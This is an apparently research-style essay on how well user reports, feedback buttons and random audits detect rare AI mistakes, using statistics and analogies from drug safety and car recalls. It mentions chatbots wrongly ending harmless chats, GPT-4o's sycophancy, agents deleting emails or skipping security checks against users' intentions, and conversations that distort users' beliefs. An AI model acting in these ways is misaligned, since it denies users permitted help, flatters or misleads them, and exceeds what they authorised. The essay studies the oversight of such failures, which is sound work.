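Many posts together can reveal a gradual change that no single post would show. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic and followed each topic over time. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it began to increase soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Each of these two topics made up only about 2% of all posts over the three years.

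The researchers then asked whether anyone could have noticed at the time. They built a monitor that compares a topic's current frequency with its earlier average and raises an alarm once the increase is too large and lasting to be explained by chance. They capped the risk of a false alarm at 10%. The monitor would have raised its first alarm about therapy on October 29, 2024, five and a half months after the release of GPT-4o and six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

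The researchers ran this test in hindsight, already knowing that therapy was a topic worth watching. October 29 is also the earliest date from several versions of the test. When the monitor used topics learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, it never raised an alarm about therapy. A company running it in 2024 might well have chosen the wrong version or watched a different topic.

About a fifth of the posts on therapy described ChatGPT's positive impact on the writer, so the trend shows a change in how people used the product and not necessarily harm. Posts also don't show how common a use is. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints about it involved emotional support or attachment. A study of how people use ChatGPT had found that only 1.9% of messages were about companionship or social or emotional issues. The complaints probably reflect how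 strongly these users felt more than how many of them there were.

### Has any rare misfire been found?

Most of the faults that user reports helped to find were common. Dai and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's sycophancy also suited social media, because it was easy to reproduce and often funny. They contrast it with accounts on Reddit of people who developed spiritual delusions while talking to ChatGPT over weeks. National magazines covered those accounts, but the response was not as quick and public, perhaps because the problem was also harder to fix.

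One well-documented report can be enough to show that an incident happened. If an agent deletes hundreds of emails and the user has the transcript, the developer doesn't need a second report before investigating. But the report doesn't show how many other people had the same problem.

A rare mistaken action is harder to find if each case looks unremarkable. Suppose Claude wrongly closes a chat about a crime novel. The novelist may be annoyed, but a screenshot of the notice would be unlikely to spread on X. To find the problem, the developer would have to receive several such reports, recognize what they had in common and confirm the pattern in its records. None of the cases above was clearly found this way.

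Phantom braking comes closest to being a rare mistake that user reports detected. It may well have been rare per mile driven. But a car that braked wrongly once every 5,000 miles would do so two or three times a year for a typical American driver, who would soon recognize the problem. If a chatbot made a mistake in two of every million conversations, most users would see it once at most. The mixed-up patient data in Hyperscribe may also be an example, since a fault that serious would probably have drawn more attention if it had been common. However, the team did not publish how often it occurred, and it is not clear that the AI model caused it.

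Appeals against bans are more encouraging evidence. If each of the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned in the first half of 2026 was a mistake, appeals revealed roughly one mistaken ban for every 270 accounts banned. Banned users have a strong reason to appeal and a formal way to do it, and someone has to decide each case. Mistaken bans are different from mistaken actions by a model, and Anthropic has not said whether the appeals revealed any pattern, such as a rule that repeatedly banned the wrong people. But the appeals do suggest that users can point out many individual mistakes when a company asks them to.

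The lack of a clear public example is only weak evidence that user reports can't find rare mistaken actions, because a developer could find one through its feedback button and fix it without telling anyone. Faults are more likely to become public when they are so large that the company has to explain them or so strange that people share them.

### What is known about wrongly ended chats

Nobody has published how often Claude wrongly ends chats, and outsiders don't know how many chats it has ended in total. Users may have posted about chats that Claude ended for no good reason, but no study has collected these posts and checked them against transcripts.

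The collections described above would probably have missed wrongly ended chats. The study of posts on X looked for scheming and instructed Claude to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, so a post about a wrongly ended chat would probably have received a low score. METR's catalogue covers agents that act against their users' intentions while carrying out tasks. The Reddit study concerns ChatGPT. None of these collections includes a report of a wrongly ended chat, but for these reasons that is almost no evidence about how often it happens.

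At least one documented example comes from an older product, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In February 2023, when the chatbot was new, a Bloomberg reporter asked how it felt about being a search engine, and it replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. The question was harmless, so the reply must have looked like a mistake to the reporter. But Microsoft had just restricted the chatbot because it gave strange and hostile answers in long conversations, and Microsoft may also have wanted it to avoid questions about its feelings. The exchange alone doesn't show whether the chatbot made a mistake or followed a rule that users disliked.

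Anthropic is in a much better position to judge such cases, but it has not published how many people have used the feedback button after Claude ended their chat, or how many of them were right to complain.

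## How many reports does a rare mistake produce?

A rare misfire may produce no reports, even over a billion conversations. The expected number of true reports depends on the number of conversations (N), the misfire rate (p) and the reporting rate (r). The inputs in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

### From conversations to reports

If a model misfires in a fraction p of conversations, N conversations contain N × p misfires on average. A fraction r of those misfires lead to a report, so the developer can expect N × p × r true reports. For example, if a chatbot has a billion conversations and wrongly ends one in every ten million, it misfires 100 times. If 1% of the affected users complain, the developer can expect one true report.

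A billion conversations is a realistic figure. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If conversations average ten messages, ChatGPT would reach a billion of them in about four days.

One expected report is an average, so the actual number may be zero. Each conversation leads to a true report with probability p × r, here one in a billion. If the N conversations are independent, the chance that none leads to one is (1 − pr)^N. When pr is tiny and N is large, this is almost exactly e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of reports. For λ = 1, this is about 37%, so the developer has about a 63% chance of getting at least one report.

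The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, also gives the chance of larger numbers of reports. The probability of exactly k reports is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. With one expected report (λ = 1), the chance is 37% for none, 37% for exactly one and 18% for exactly two. That leaves 8% for three or more, and three is roughly the number at which a developer might begin to see a pattern.

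| Expected reports | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 2 | 86% | 32% |
| 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

To have a 95% chance of at least three reports, the developer needs about 6.3 expected reports, which would take about 6.3 billion conversations in this example. It could also try to raise the reporting rate. If 10% of the affected users complained instead of 1%, the chance of three or more reports from the same billion conversations would rise from 8% to 99.7%.

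Drug safety researchers have done similar calculations. In *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992) modelled how likely doctors' voluntary reports were to reveal a new side effect. The chance of at least one report was generally low, and so was the chance of concluding that the link with the drug was not a coincidence. They inferred that when voluntary reports do identify a new risk, the drug and the harm are probably strongly linked.

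The Poisson figures assume that misfires happen independently, which is often wrong for software. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which also multiplies query volume by failure probability, calls the result a first-order approximation for this reason. A faulty update can cause many misfires in one week and none in the next. Suppose half of all months have no misfires and the other half have enough to produce two reports on average. The overall average is still one report a month, but the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 43%, and the chance of three or more doubles to 16%. Clustering therefore makes months with no reports more likely, but also months with a batch of reports that someone notices.

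### What zero reports rule out

Surgeons faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when some claimed no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a formula now called the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, its true rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

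The rule comes from the chance of seeing no complications in n operations, which is (1 − q)^n, or about e^(−nq), if the true rate is q. The upper limit is the value of q that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, nq must be about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, the death rate could still be 1%. An analyst who accepts 90% confidence instead of 95% can replace the 3 with 2.3, as *SignalCount* (2026) does in a system for estimating how many records in a database match a description.

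By the same rule, if a developer runs 300,000 test conversations without a misfire, the misfire rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a billion real conversations would contain about 10,000 misfires. To get around this limit of testing, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes measuring how close the tested queries come to causing a failure and extrapolating to the much larger number of queries in real use.

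For user reports, N × r replaces n, because a misfire becomes known only if the user reports it. With a 1% reporting rate, a billion conversations are equivalent to only 10 million checked ones. If no true reports arrive, p is at most about 3/(N × r), or 3 in ten million, so the billion conversations could still contain about 300 misfires.

This limit depends on the reporting rate r, which the developer may only be guessing. If r is really 0.1%, the limit rises tenfold to 3 per million, and the same lack of reports is compatible with 3,000 misfires. A developer that is unsure of r should therefore use the lowest plausible value, because otherwise it could conclude that its product is safe when users are just not reporting misfires.

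*Missing data as data* gives a comparable example about crime. If 99% of a city's people say they have not had a burglary, burglaries are at least rare there. If only 10% say so and the rest don't answer, we know much less. Feedback buttons are less informative than either survey because hardly anyone presses one to say that nothing went wrong. A user who reports nothing may have had a chat that went well, missed the mistake, or thought complaining was pointless.

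A single confirmed report raises the upper limit on the expected number of reports only from 3 to about 4.7. In the example with a 1% reporting rate, the limit on p rises from 3 to 4.7 in ten million. The report proves that the misfire can happen, but it leaves the rate almost as uncertain as before.

Treating the upper limit as an estimate of the rate is also a mistake. Suppose an old model has had 10 billion conversations and a new one 100 million, with no reports about either and a 1% reporting rate for both. The upper limit is 100 times higher for the new model, but only because it has had fewer conversations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire when later decisions depend on them. It recommends combining the data with whatever else is known, such as how often similar models have made the mistake, and working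 with the full range of plausible rates.

Sometimes even the upper limit is too high to be useful. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, describe a drug tested on 6,000 patients for six months each, a total of 3,000 patient-years. If no patient has liver failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. But if the normal rate is 1 per 100,000, the drug could multiply the risk almost a hundredfold and still be consistent with the trial. A chatbot developer would have the same problem if it considered one misfire in ten million conversations unacceptable but could rule out only rates above one in a hundred thousand.

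### Why most complaints may be wrong

The examples so far have counted only true reports. In practice, users also send false ones, and true reports can be a very small share of the total when misfires are a small share of all firings.

Suppose again that Claude ends 10,000 chats, 200 of them by mistake. If 5% of the users cut off by mistake complain, they send 10 true reports. Claude followed the rules in ending the other 9,800 chats, but some of those users are angry or have misunderstood the rules. If 3% of the 9,800 complain, they send 294 false reports. Only 10 of the 304 reports are true, a precision of about 3%.

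Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer. Let m be the misfire share and c the fraction of correctly cut-off users who complain:

precision = (m × r) / (m × r + (1 − m) × c) = (0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.033

Users whose chats Claude ended mistakenly are 5/3 times as likely to complain as users whose chats it ended correctly. A complaint therefore raises the probability of a mistaken ending only from 2% to 3.3%, because correct endings outnumber mistaken ones by 49 to 1. The earlier example, with 20 true reports and 30 false ones, had a precision of 40% mainly because it assumed far fewer complaints from users whose chats Claude had ended correctly.

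If clearer rules cut false complaints by reducing c from 3% to 0.3%, about 29 false reports would remain and the precision would rise from 3% to 25%. A more prominent feedback button would probably increase complaints from both groups. If it doubled them, the precision would stay at 3%, but the developer would receive 20 true reports instead of 10 and have twice as many reports to read.

Appeals against account bans at Anthropic show that a precision this low is realistic. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4% of the number of appeals. The share was about 3% in both halves of 2025, when Anthropic overturned 1,000 bans on 35,000 appeals and then 1,700 on 52,000. The comparison is loose, partly because reviewers could reject a justified appeal.

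In the first half of 2026, the share of appeals that succeeded jumped to almost 11%. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, fewer correctly banned people may have appealed, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. The number of appeals per ban hardly changed from the previous half-year, which makes a big fall in unjustified appeals less likely. The published totals aren't enough to determine the cause, and a random audit of the bans would provide much better evidence.

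False reports are less of a problem when a complaint has few innocent explanations. *False-Positives in Spontaneous Reporting* (Bégaud and colleagues, 1994) calculates how many reports of a side effect would arrive by coincidence, from patients who would have fallen ill anyway. The expected number is the normal risk of the illness, times the number of patients, times the share of cases that somebody reports. For very rare illnesses, this number is so low that more than three reports are a strong warning.

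The rule of thumb doesn't apply to common problems. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* gives a normal risk of 0.00012% for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction, and 1.1% for pathological gambling. If a million patients took a drug and doctors reported 10% of cases, we would expect about 0.12 coincidental reports of the skin reaction and 1,100 of gambling. "Claude emailed my employer without asking" is closer to the skin reaction. Most users will never have a reason to write that, so even a few reports deserve attention. "Claude closed my chat" is closer to gambling, since thousands of chats that Claude was right to end can produce the same complaint.

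### What a random audit adds

If the developer logs every ended chat, it can have experts read a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 endings instead of relying on complaints. If there are 200 misfires in total, the sample should contain about 10. Finding exactly 10 would give an estimated misfire share of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3.6%, or 100 to 360 misfires among all the endings.

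The audit and the complaints each turn up about 10 misfires. Reading the complaints is a little more efficient, at about 30 cases per misfire compared with 50 for the audit. But the 10 true complaints could come from 200 misfires if 5% are reported, or from 1,000 if 1% are. The audit can distinguish between the two because it does not depend on who chose to complain. Its main weakness is its small sample, and even reading 2,000 endings instead of 500 would narrow the interval only to about 1.5% to 2.7%.

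Pinterest has compared random sampling with user reports on a large scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has drawn a daily random sample of what users see for over a year and uses a language model to check it for rule violations. Across Pinterest's policies, the measured share of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. False complaints alone can't explain the mismatch, because these reports had already passed a check. Some harms go largely unreported, and some users don't report forbidden content because they were looking for it.

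Pinterest also gives suspicious content a higher chance of entering the sample and corrects for this afterwards. The same could work for ended chats. Suppose a program marks 1,000 of the 10,000 endings as suspicious, and these contain 120 of the 200 misfires. Experts read 250 suspicious endings and 250 of the others. Each suspicious ending they read stands for 4 endings, and each of the others stands for 36. On average, the experts find 32 misfires, instead of 10 in a random sample of 500, and the weighted total is still 200. The estimate of the total is only about a tenth more precise, because each misfire found among the other endings adds 36 to it. But the extra cases help the developer find out what goes wrong. A complaint could be one reason for marking an ending as suspicious, as long as the developer applies the correct weights and doesn't just add the reported chats to a random sample.

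An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 endings, but its mistakes would affect the result. If it recognized 90% of misfires and wrongly flagged 1% of correct endings, it would flag 180 misfires and 98 correct endings. The apparent misfire share would be 2.78% instead of 2%. Developers can correct for this if they have measured both rates against expert judgments. Subtracting 1 percentage point from 2.78% and dividing by 0.89 (the difference between 90% and 1%) gives 2%.

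The audit might still miss an unusual kind of misfire. If only five of the 10,000 endings were of that kind, a random sample of 500 would have a 77% chance of missing all five. At a 5% reporting rate, the chance that none of the five users complains is also 77%, so reports would do no better. Reports work better when an unusual mistake does more harm and so prompts more complaints. If 40% of these users reported it, the chance of at least one report would be 92%.

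### Mistakes that leave no marker in the logs

Chats that Claude ends are easy to audit because Claude has to call a particular tool to end one, and the developer can list every call. Other actions are harder to find. For example, an AI agent might cancel a hotel booking without permission by clicking through an ordinary website. The log contains those clicks along with millions of harmless ones, and nothing marks them as a cancellation.

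Suppose the agent carries out 100 million tasks and wrongly cancels a booking in 200 of them. A random audit of 500 tasks would have a 0.1% chance of including at least one of these cases. Experts would have to read 5 million tasks to expect to find 10. An AI reviewer could read all 100 million, but if it wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless tasks, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms. Dobi and colleagues point out that even at a much higher prevalence of 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

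If the developer received 304 complaints about cancelled bookings and only 10 were true, each complaint would still be about 16,000 times as likely to concern a wrongful cancellation as a task picked at random. That makes complaints an excellent place to start looking for wrongful cancellations, even though the same 3% precision makes them a poor guide to ended chats.

The developer still could not learn the rate from the complaints. Dividing its 10 true reports by the 100 million tasks would give one misfire in 10 million, a twentieth of the true rate. Hammad and colleagues note that regulatory guidance in medicine advises against using voluntary reports this way to say how common a side effect is. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, likewise warns that none of its counts estimates how often failures happen. It has no count of all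 the tasks that agents carried out, and each event gets one entry no matter how many victims it had.

But a confirmed complaint can make an audit possible. Once engineers have seen one wrongful cancellation, they can search the logs for other cases where the agent visited the same pages and clicked the same buttons. If the search finds 20,000 cancellations, most of them requested by users, experts can read a random sample. The search won't find mistakes that involve different steps, so the developer will still depend on users to report those.

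## Who reports, who stays silent, and how far does this distort the count?

The calculations above assumed a fixed reporting rate, but the rate differs between groups of people and changes over time. A low but steady rate would still allow comparisons. If users always reported 5% of misfires, twice as many reports would mean about twice as many misfires. Mengesha and colleagues therefore argue that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers as long as the biases stay stable. But publicity and novelty can change the reporting rate within weeks, and when they do, trends are misleading too.

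### How much goes unreported

Medicine has good measurements of under-reporting, because researchers can compare the drug reactions that doctors report with those that intensive monitoring finds. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. Ten reports would therefore stand for about 170 reactions at the median rate, 56 if 82% went unreported, and 500 if 98% did.

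Serious harm often goes unreported. In some studies of general practice, 80% of serious drug reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all drug reactions. In hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions went unreported.

Even similar illnesses can have very different reporting rates. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction. The national monitoring program had received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian center, staff had filed reports for about 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. A developer that assumed its product had the same reporting rate as another company's could be wrong by just as much.

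García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why health professionals don't report adverse drug reactions. Ignorance, such as the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, came up in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, such as putting the report off, in 85%. Fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion came up in 45%, and fear of a lawsuit in 29%. These are percentages of studies, not of health professionals. Many people also never notice anything to report. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*, 43 of the 55 professionals who had never sent a report said they would have done so if they had recognized a suspected reaction.

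Patients give similar reasons for not reporting, according to Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*. In all three studies that found a link with education, better-educated patients were more likely to report. The findings on age are contradictory. None of the studies in either review described the people who did not answer the survey, so this research on non-reporting comes entirely from people who were willing to fill in a form. Estimates for particular groups are also scarce. Germany, for example, has no current figures on under-reporting by sex, age or type of reporter, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*.

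Chatbot users probably have much the same reasons for not reporting. Someone who can start a new chat with one click gains little by explaining what went wrong in the last one. Users may also assume that the company already knows, since it has the transcript.

### Publicity and the Toyota complaints

In August 2009, four people died near San Diego in a Lexus whose accelerator pedal had caught on a floor mat. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, announced a recall of 3.8 million vehicles that October, and Congress held hearings early in 2010. *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control Systems* (2011), a report by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, examined about 3,000 complaints the regulator had received over the previous ten years about Toyotas that accelerated by themselves. 71% of them had arrived after the recall, at roughly fifty times the earlier monthly rate.

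The dates of the incidents suggest that much of the surge came from a change in reporting. Over the decade, owners filed 64% of complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, they filed only 42% of unintended acceleration complaints that quickly, and a quarter of those complaints concerned incidents more than a year old. The pattern is even clearer in complaints about deaths. The regulator received 11 in almost ten years, then 39 more in five months, and half of the 39 concerned crashes more than two years old. Publicity also brought in more complaints about other faults and other manufacturers' cars.

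Investigators then inspected 58 vehicles from recent crashes. Six had no usable data from the car's event recorder, and 12 did not involve unintended acceleration. Of the other 40, one had a pedal trapped by a floor mat. The regulator believes the driver most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake in the remaining 39. The recorder showed no braking in 29 of those. NASA engineers also analyzed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software and found no electronic flaw that could cause dangerous high-speed acceleration, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019).

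The floor-mat defect was real, and the regulator had found it in 2007 from five complaints. Unusually, these drivers said they had pressed the accelerator on purpose and the car kept accelerating after they lifted their foot. Their five detailed, similar accounts were more useful than the thousands of complaints that followed. Three days before the San Diego crash, a different customer had complained to the dealership that the mat had trapped the pedal in the same car, but that report did not reach the regulator in time.

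Safety Research & Strategies (2011) disputed that publicity explains the complaints. It said that before any news coverage, owners of Toyota Camrys with electronic throttles had complained at significantly higher rates than owners of other Camrys. If so, publicity can't account for that difference. An electronic fault could, but so could drivers confusing the pedals. The regulator's tests found that the new accelerator felt somewhat like the brake pedal, which could in theory make such confusion more common, though the regulator had no evidence that it did.

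An older case shows that publicity and a real difference between cars can both raise the number of complaints. The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* describes the Audi 5000, which in the 1980s drew 556 complaints of unintended acceleration per 100,000 cars, compared with an average of 28 for all cars. A critical television program had added to the total. Investigators concluded that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal, but also suspected that the car's unfamiliar pedal and seat layout made this mistake more likely. The complaints therefore probably reflected something unusual about the car, even though the owners had probably mistaken the cause.

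An AI developer can separate old cases from new ones more easily than a car regulator can, because every ended chat has a date. Suppose a popular post about wrongly ended chats brings in 500 reports in a week. If 400 of them concern chats from earlier months, the surge mostly reflects a change in reporting. If publicity also makes users quicker to report new chats, the dates help less, and the developer would need to audit the same number of endings from before and after the post.

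Outsiders who rely on news have a harder time counting incidents. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. They propose adjusting incident counts for delay, media attention and how much people use the technology, but found that no statistical model of this kind could determine the risk without expert judgment.

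### Reports after a launch

Reports about a new drug sometimes peak around the end of its second year on the market and then decline. Researchers call this the Weber effect. A common explanation is that doctors watch a new drug closely and later stop reporting reactions they already know about.

Evidence is mixed on whether reports are most frequent soon after a product's launch and then decline. US reports about shingles vaccines fit this pattern. *Safety profile of herpes zoster vaccines in the United States* counts about 16,800 reports a year in 2018 and 2019, soon after the vaccine Shingrix became available, and 5,537 in 2023, although it suggests that the decline had several causes. *Diverging Safety Signals* examined three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, and only one showed the pattern.

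A much broader analysis, of 62 drugs approved in the US between 2006 and 2010, found little sign of the Weber effect (Reactions Weekly, *Little evidence of Weber effect in US FAERS*, 2014). AdverseEvents, a health informatics company, did the analysis, and its press release (2014) presented the result as removing a limitation of FAERS, the US database of reported drug reactions. The company may have had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but an internal analysis by the US drug regulator did not find the effect either, according to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace*. The regulator's campaigns for more reporting may have changed the older pattern.

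Something similar could happen with a chatbot within weeks. Users who have just heard that Claude can end chats may report every odd case, then report fewer as they get used to the notice. Suppose misfires stay at 200 a month while the reporting rate falls from 10% to 4%. True reports would drop from 20 to 8 a month, and a developer that had just changed the model's instructions might wrongly conclude that the change had reduced misfires.

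The drug studies disagree, so applying a standard correction for a product's age would be risky. Comparing two models in their first month is fairer than comparing a new model with a year-old one. Even that comparison fails if one launch gets far more press coverage than the other.

### Who rates a chat

AI companies rarely publish the share of chats that users rate. The closest figure comes from doctors using the AI scribes discussed earlier, who commented on fewer than 1% of appointments. The rate for a consumer chatbot could be higher, because a thumbs-down takes less effort than a comment, or lower, because its users don't have a doctor's professional duty to get the notes right.

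Users who do give ratings may like a conversation that harms them. Anthropic's 2026 study *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to disempower users, which means leaving them with distorted beliefs or leading them to judgments or actions that don't reflect their own values. About one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort users' beliefs. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

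Users gave lower ratings than usual when they seemed to have adopted Claude's value judgments or acted on its advice in ways they regretted. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably. They can't report the problem because they aren't aware of it.

Most of these conversations involve bad answers rather than actions the model initiated, but an unauthorized action can please a user too. An agent that skips a security check to finish a task sooner may well get a thumbs-up. Ratings could then improve while mistaken actions became more common.

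### Users who can't complain, or won't

If the company closes a user's account, the user may no longer be able to open the chat where the mistake happened. They can appeal the ban, but the appeal is about whether the ban was right, so a wrongly ended chat from the week before may never come up.

Other users would rather not draw attention to themselves. Sending feedback lets staff read the conversation, which may deter someone who was writing about an affair, drug use or a court case. This reluctance may have grown since November 2026, when ending a chat became a way to enforce Anthropic's rule against cruelty, because a user who complains now also shows the company possible evidence against them.

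Some users will think they deserved to have their conversation ended. Someone who swore at Claude once may be too embarrassed to report it, even if Claude ended the conversation by mistake. Dai and colleagues would also accept reports from people close to a user, which could help when the user is too ashamed or too unwell to report and someone else knows what happened.

Differences in reporting rates distort the apparent mix of mistakes as well as their number. Suppose that of 200 mistakes, 100 affect people writing fiction, 80 affect people who swore mildly, and 20 affect people in a mental health crisis. If the three groups report 10%, 2% and 1% of their cases, the developer can expect about 12 reports, 10 of them about fiction. Fiction would make up 85% of the reports but only half of the mistakes. The developer would have an 82% chance of receiving no reports from the people in crisis,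 whose cases are probably the most serious.

### Estimating the rate from duplicate reports

Cities similarly don't know about the fallen trees and potholes that nobody reports. In *Equity in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu and Garg (2022) estimated how quickly residents report such problems, without using separate inspections. The first report shows that a tree has fallen, and any further reports before the city removes it show how often passers-by report fallen trees.

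Suppose fallen trees stay in place for ten days after the first report, and each receives an average of two more reports in that time. That is a rate of 0.2 reports a day. If reports arrive independently at that rate, a tree that lies on the street for five days has a 63% chance (1 − e^(−1)) of being reported at least once. Using data from New York and Chicago, Liu and Garg found that some neighborhoods report similar problems about three times as quickly as others.

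The method works poorly for private chats. Many people can see a fallen tree, but usually only one person sees a wrongly ended chat. If that person writes twice, the second message doesn't help estimate how likely other users are to report. Treating a faulty update as the event and counting every complaint about it would measure how quickly the developer hears about the update, not what share of the misfires users report. The method could work for an agent that acts in front of a group, for example by deleting a file that 20 colleagues share.

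### Comparing reports with an audit

Capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, also works for estimating how many mistaken actions a model makes. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and release them. The share of marked fish in a later catch shows roughly what fraction of all the fish they marked. For mistaken actions, user reports serve as the marks and an audit serves as the second catch.

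Suppose a developer confirms 60 user reports of wrongly ended chats. A separate random audit finds 50 misfires, and users had also reported 3 of those 50. The estimated reporting rate is 3/50, or 6%. If 60 reports represent 6% of all misfires, there were about 1,000:

total misfires ≈ (confirmed reports × misfires in the audit) / misfires in both = (60 × 50) / 3 = 1,000

An estimate based on three overlapping cases is very uncertain. Two overlaps would have given an estimate of 1,500, and four would have given 750. The 95% confidence interval for the reporting rate runs from about 1.3% to 16.5%, which corresponds to about 360 to 4,800 misfires. The simple formula also tends to overestimate the total when there are few overlaps. A standard correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives about 780.

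For ended chats, the developer can estimate the reporting rate better if it knows what share of the endings it audited. Suppose there were 20,000 endings and experts read a random 1,000 of them, or 5%. Multiplying the 50 misfires by 20 again gives 1,000, but the interval is now roughly 750 to 1,300 because the estimate depends on 50 cases instead of 3. Dividing the 60 reports by the ends of that interval gives a reporting rate between about 4.6% and 8%.

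Capture-recapture is more useful when nobody knows what share of the misfires the audit covered. For example, a log search for wrongly cancelled bookings can find only cancellations that follow a familiar series of clicks. But the method then depends heavily on the assumption that users are as likely to report the misfires the search finds as the ones it misses.

That assumption often fails because obvious mistakes are easier for both users and the search to find. Suppose 200 of 1,000 misfires are obvious and 800 are subtle. Users report 40 of the obvious ones and 20 of the subtle ones, and the search finds 20 obvious and 30 subtle ones. The expected overlap is then 4.75 cases instead of 3, so the formula gives about 630 misfires instead of 1,000. If the search mainly finds mistakes that users can't see, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. The estimate leaves out misfires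 that neither users nor the search could ever detect.

A random audit with accurate reviewers avoids this problem even if some users report far more than others. But if the developer adds chats to the audit because users complained about them, the audit is no longer random, so the overlap with user reports will be too large and the estimated total too low.

The reports and the audit must also cover the same period and use the same definition of a misfire, and users need enough time to complain before the developer counts the overlap. The developer also has to match each report to the right chat. If it failed to match one of the three overlapping reports, its estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. A report sent with the feedback button should be easy to match, but an anonymous post on social media may be impossible to match.

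### Asking every affected user

A developer could ask everyone whose chat Claude ended whether they think it was a mistake, instead of waiting for complaints. The car regulator did something similar in its floor mat investigation, which began with five complaints. According to the National Academies, it sent questionnaires to over 1,800 owners of one of the affected Lexus models. About 600 replied, and about 60 of them said they had experienced unintended acceleration.

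Two-thirds of the owners still didn't reply to the survey. If none of them had experienced the problem, the share among all owners surveyed would be about 3% instead of 10%. Owners who had a frightening experience were probably more likely to reply, so the true figure may well be between 3% and 10%, though the replies alone can't confirm this.

When Claude ends a chat, the notice could include the question, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" as answers. A "no" would be more informative than an unused feedback button, which means very little. Other users would not see the question, so it would not bother them.

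Asking would also produce many more false reports. Suppose Claude ends 10,000 chats, 200 of them by mistake, and 60% of users answer whether or not the ending was a mistake. If 70% of the wrongly cut-off users who answer say "yes", and so do 15% of the others who answer, the developer gets 84 true reports and 882 false ones. The earlier examples produced only 10 or 20 true reports, but precision here is only about 9%. The developer would still miss 116 mistakes, 80 because the user never answered and 36 because the user answered but didn't say "yes".

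The developer could estimate those hidden cases by having experts read a random sample of chats from each group, including users who didn't answer. This would also show whether silent users had experienced different kinds of mistakes. The wording of the question matters too, because users may not know the rules well enough to judge whether Claude broke them. But they can say what they were trying to do, which may not be clear from the transcript.

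The same question is much harder to ask about actions the user can't see. If a model mistakenly emails a stranger, for example, the developer would have to ask the stranger.

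## How does medicine find rare harms in voluntary reports?

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete and biased reports for more than sixty years and still discover new dangers in them. They use the reports to decide what to investigate, then look for better evidence before they conclude that a drug caused the harm.

### From thalidomide to today's systems

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe malformations in thousands of babies before it left the market there in late 1961. No authority was collecting reports of side effects, so the discovery depended on individual doctors. In a 1961 letter to *The Lancet*, the Australian doctor William McBride reported malformations in about 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with the usual 1.5%, according to *An historical overview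 over Pharmacovigilance*. The German doctor Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion at about the same time.

Few side effects are as easy to notice as a thirteenfold increase in a visible, terrible harm. But if a drug harms one patient in 10,000, most doctors who prescribe it will never see a case and the rest will see only one, so someone has to combine their reports.

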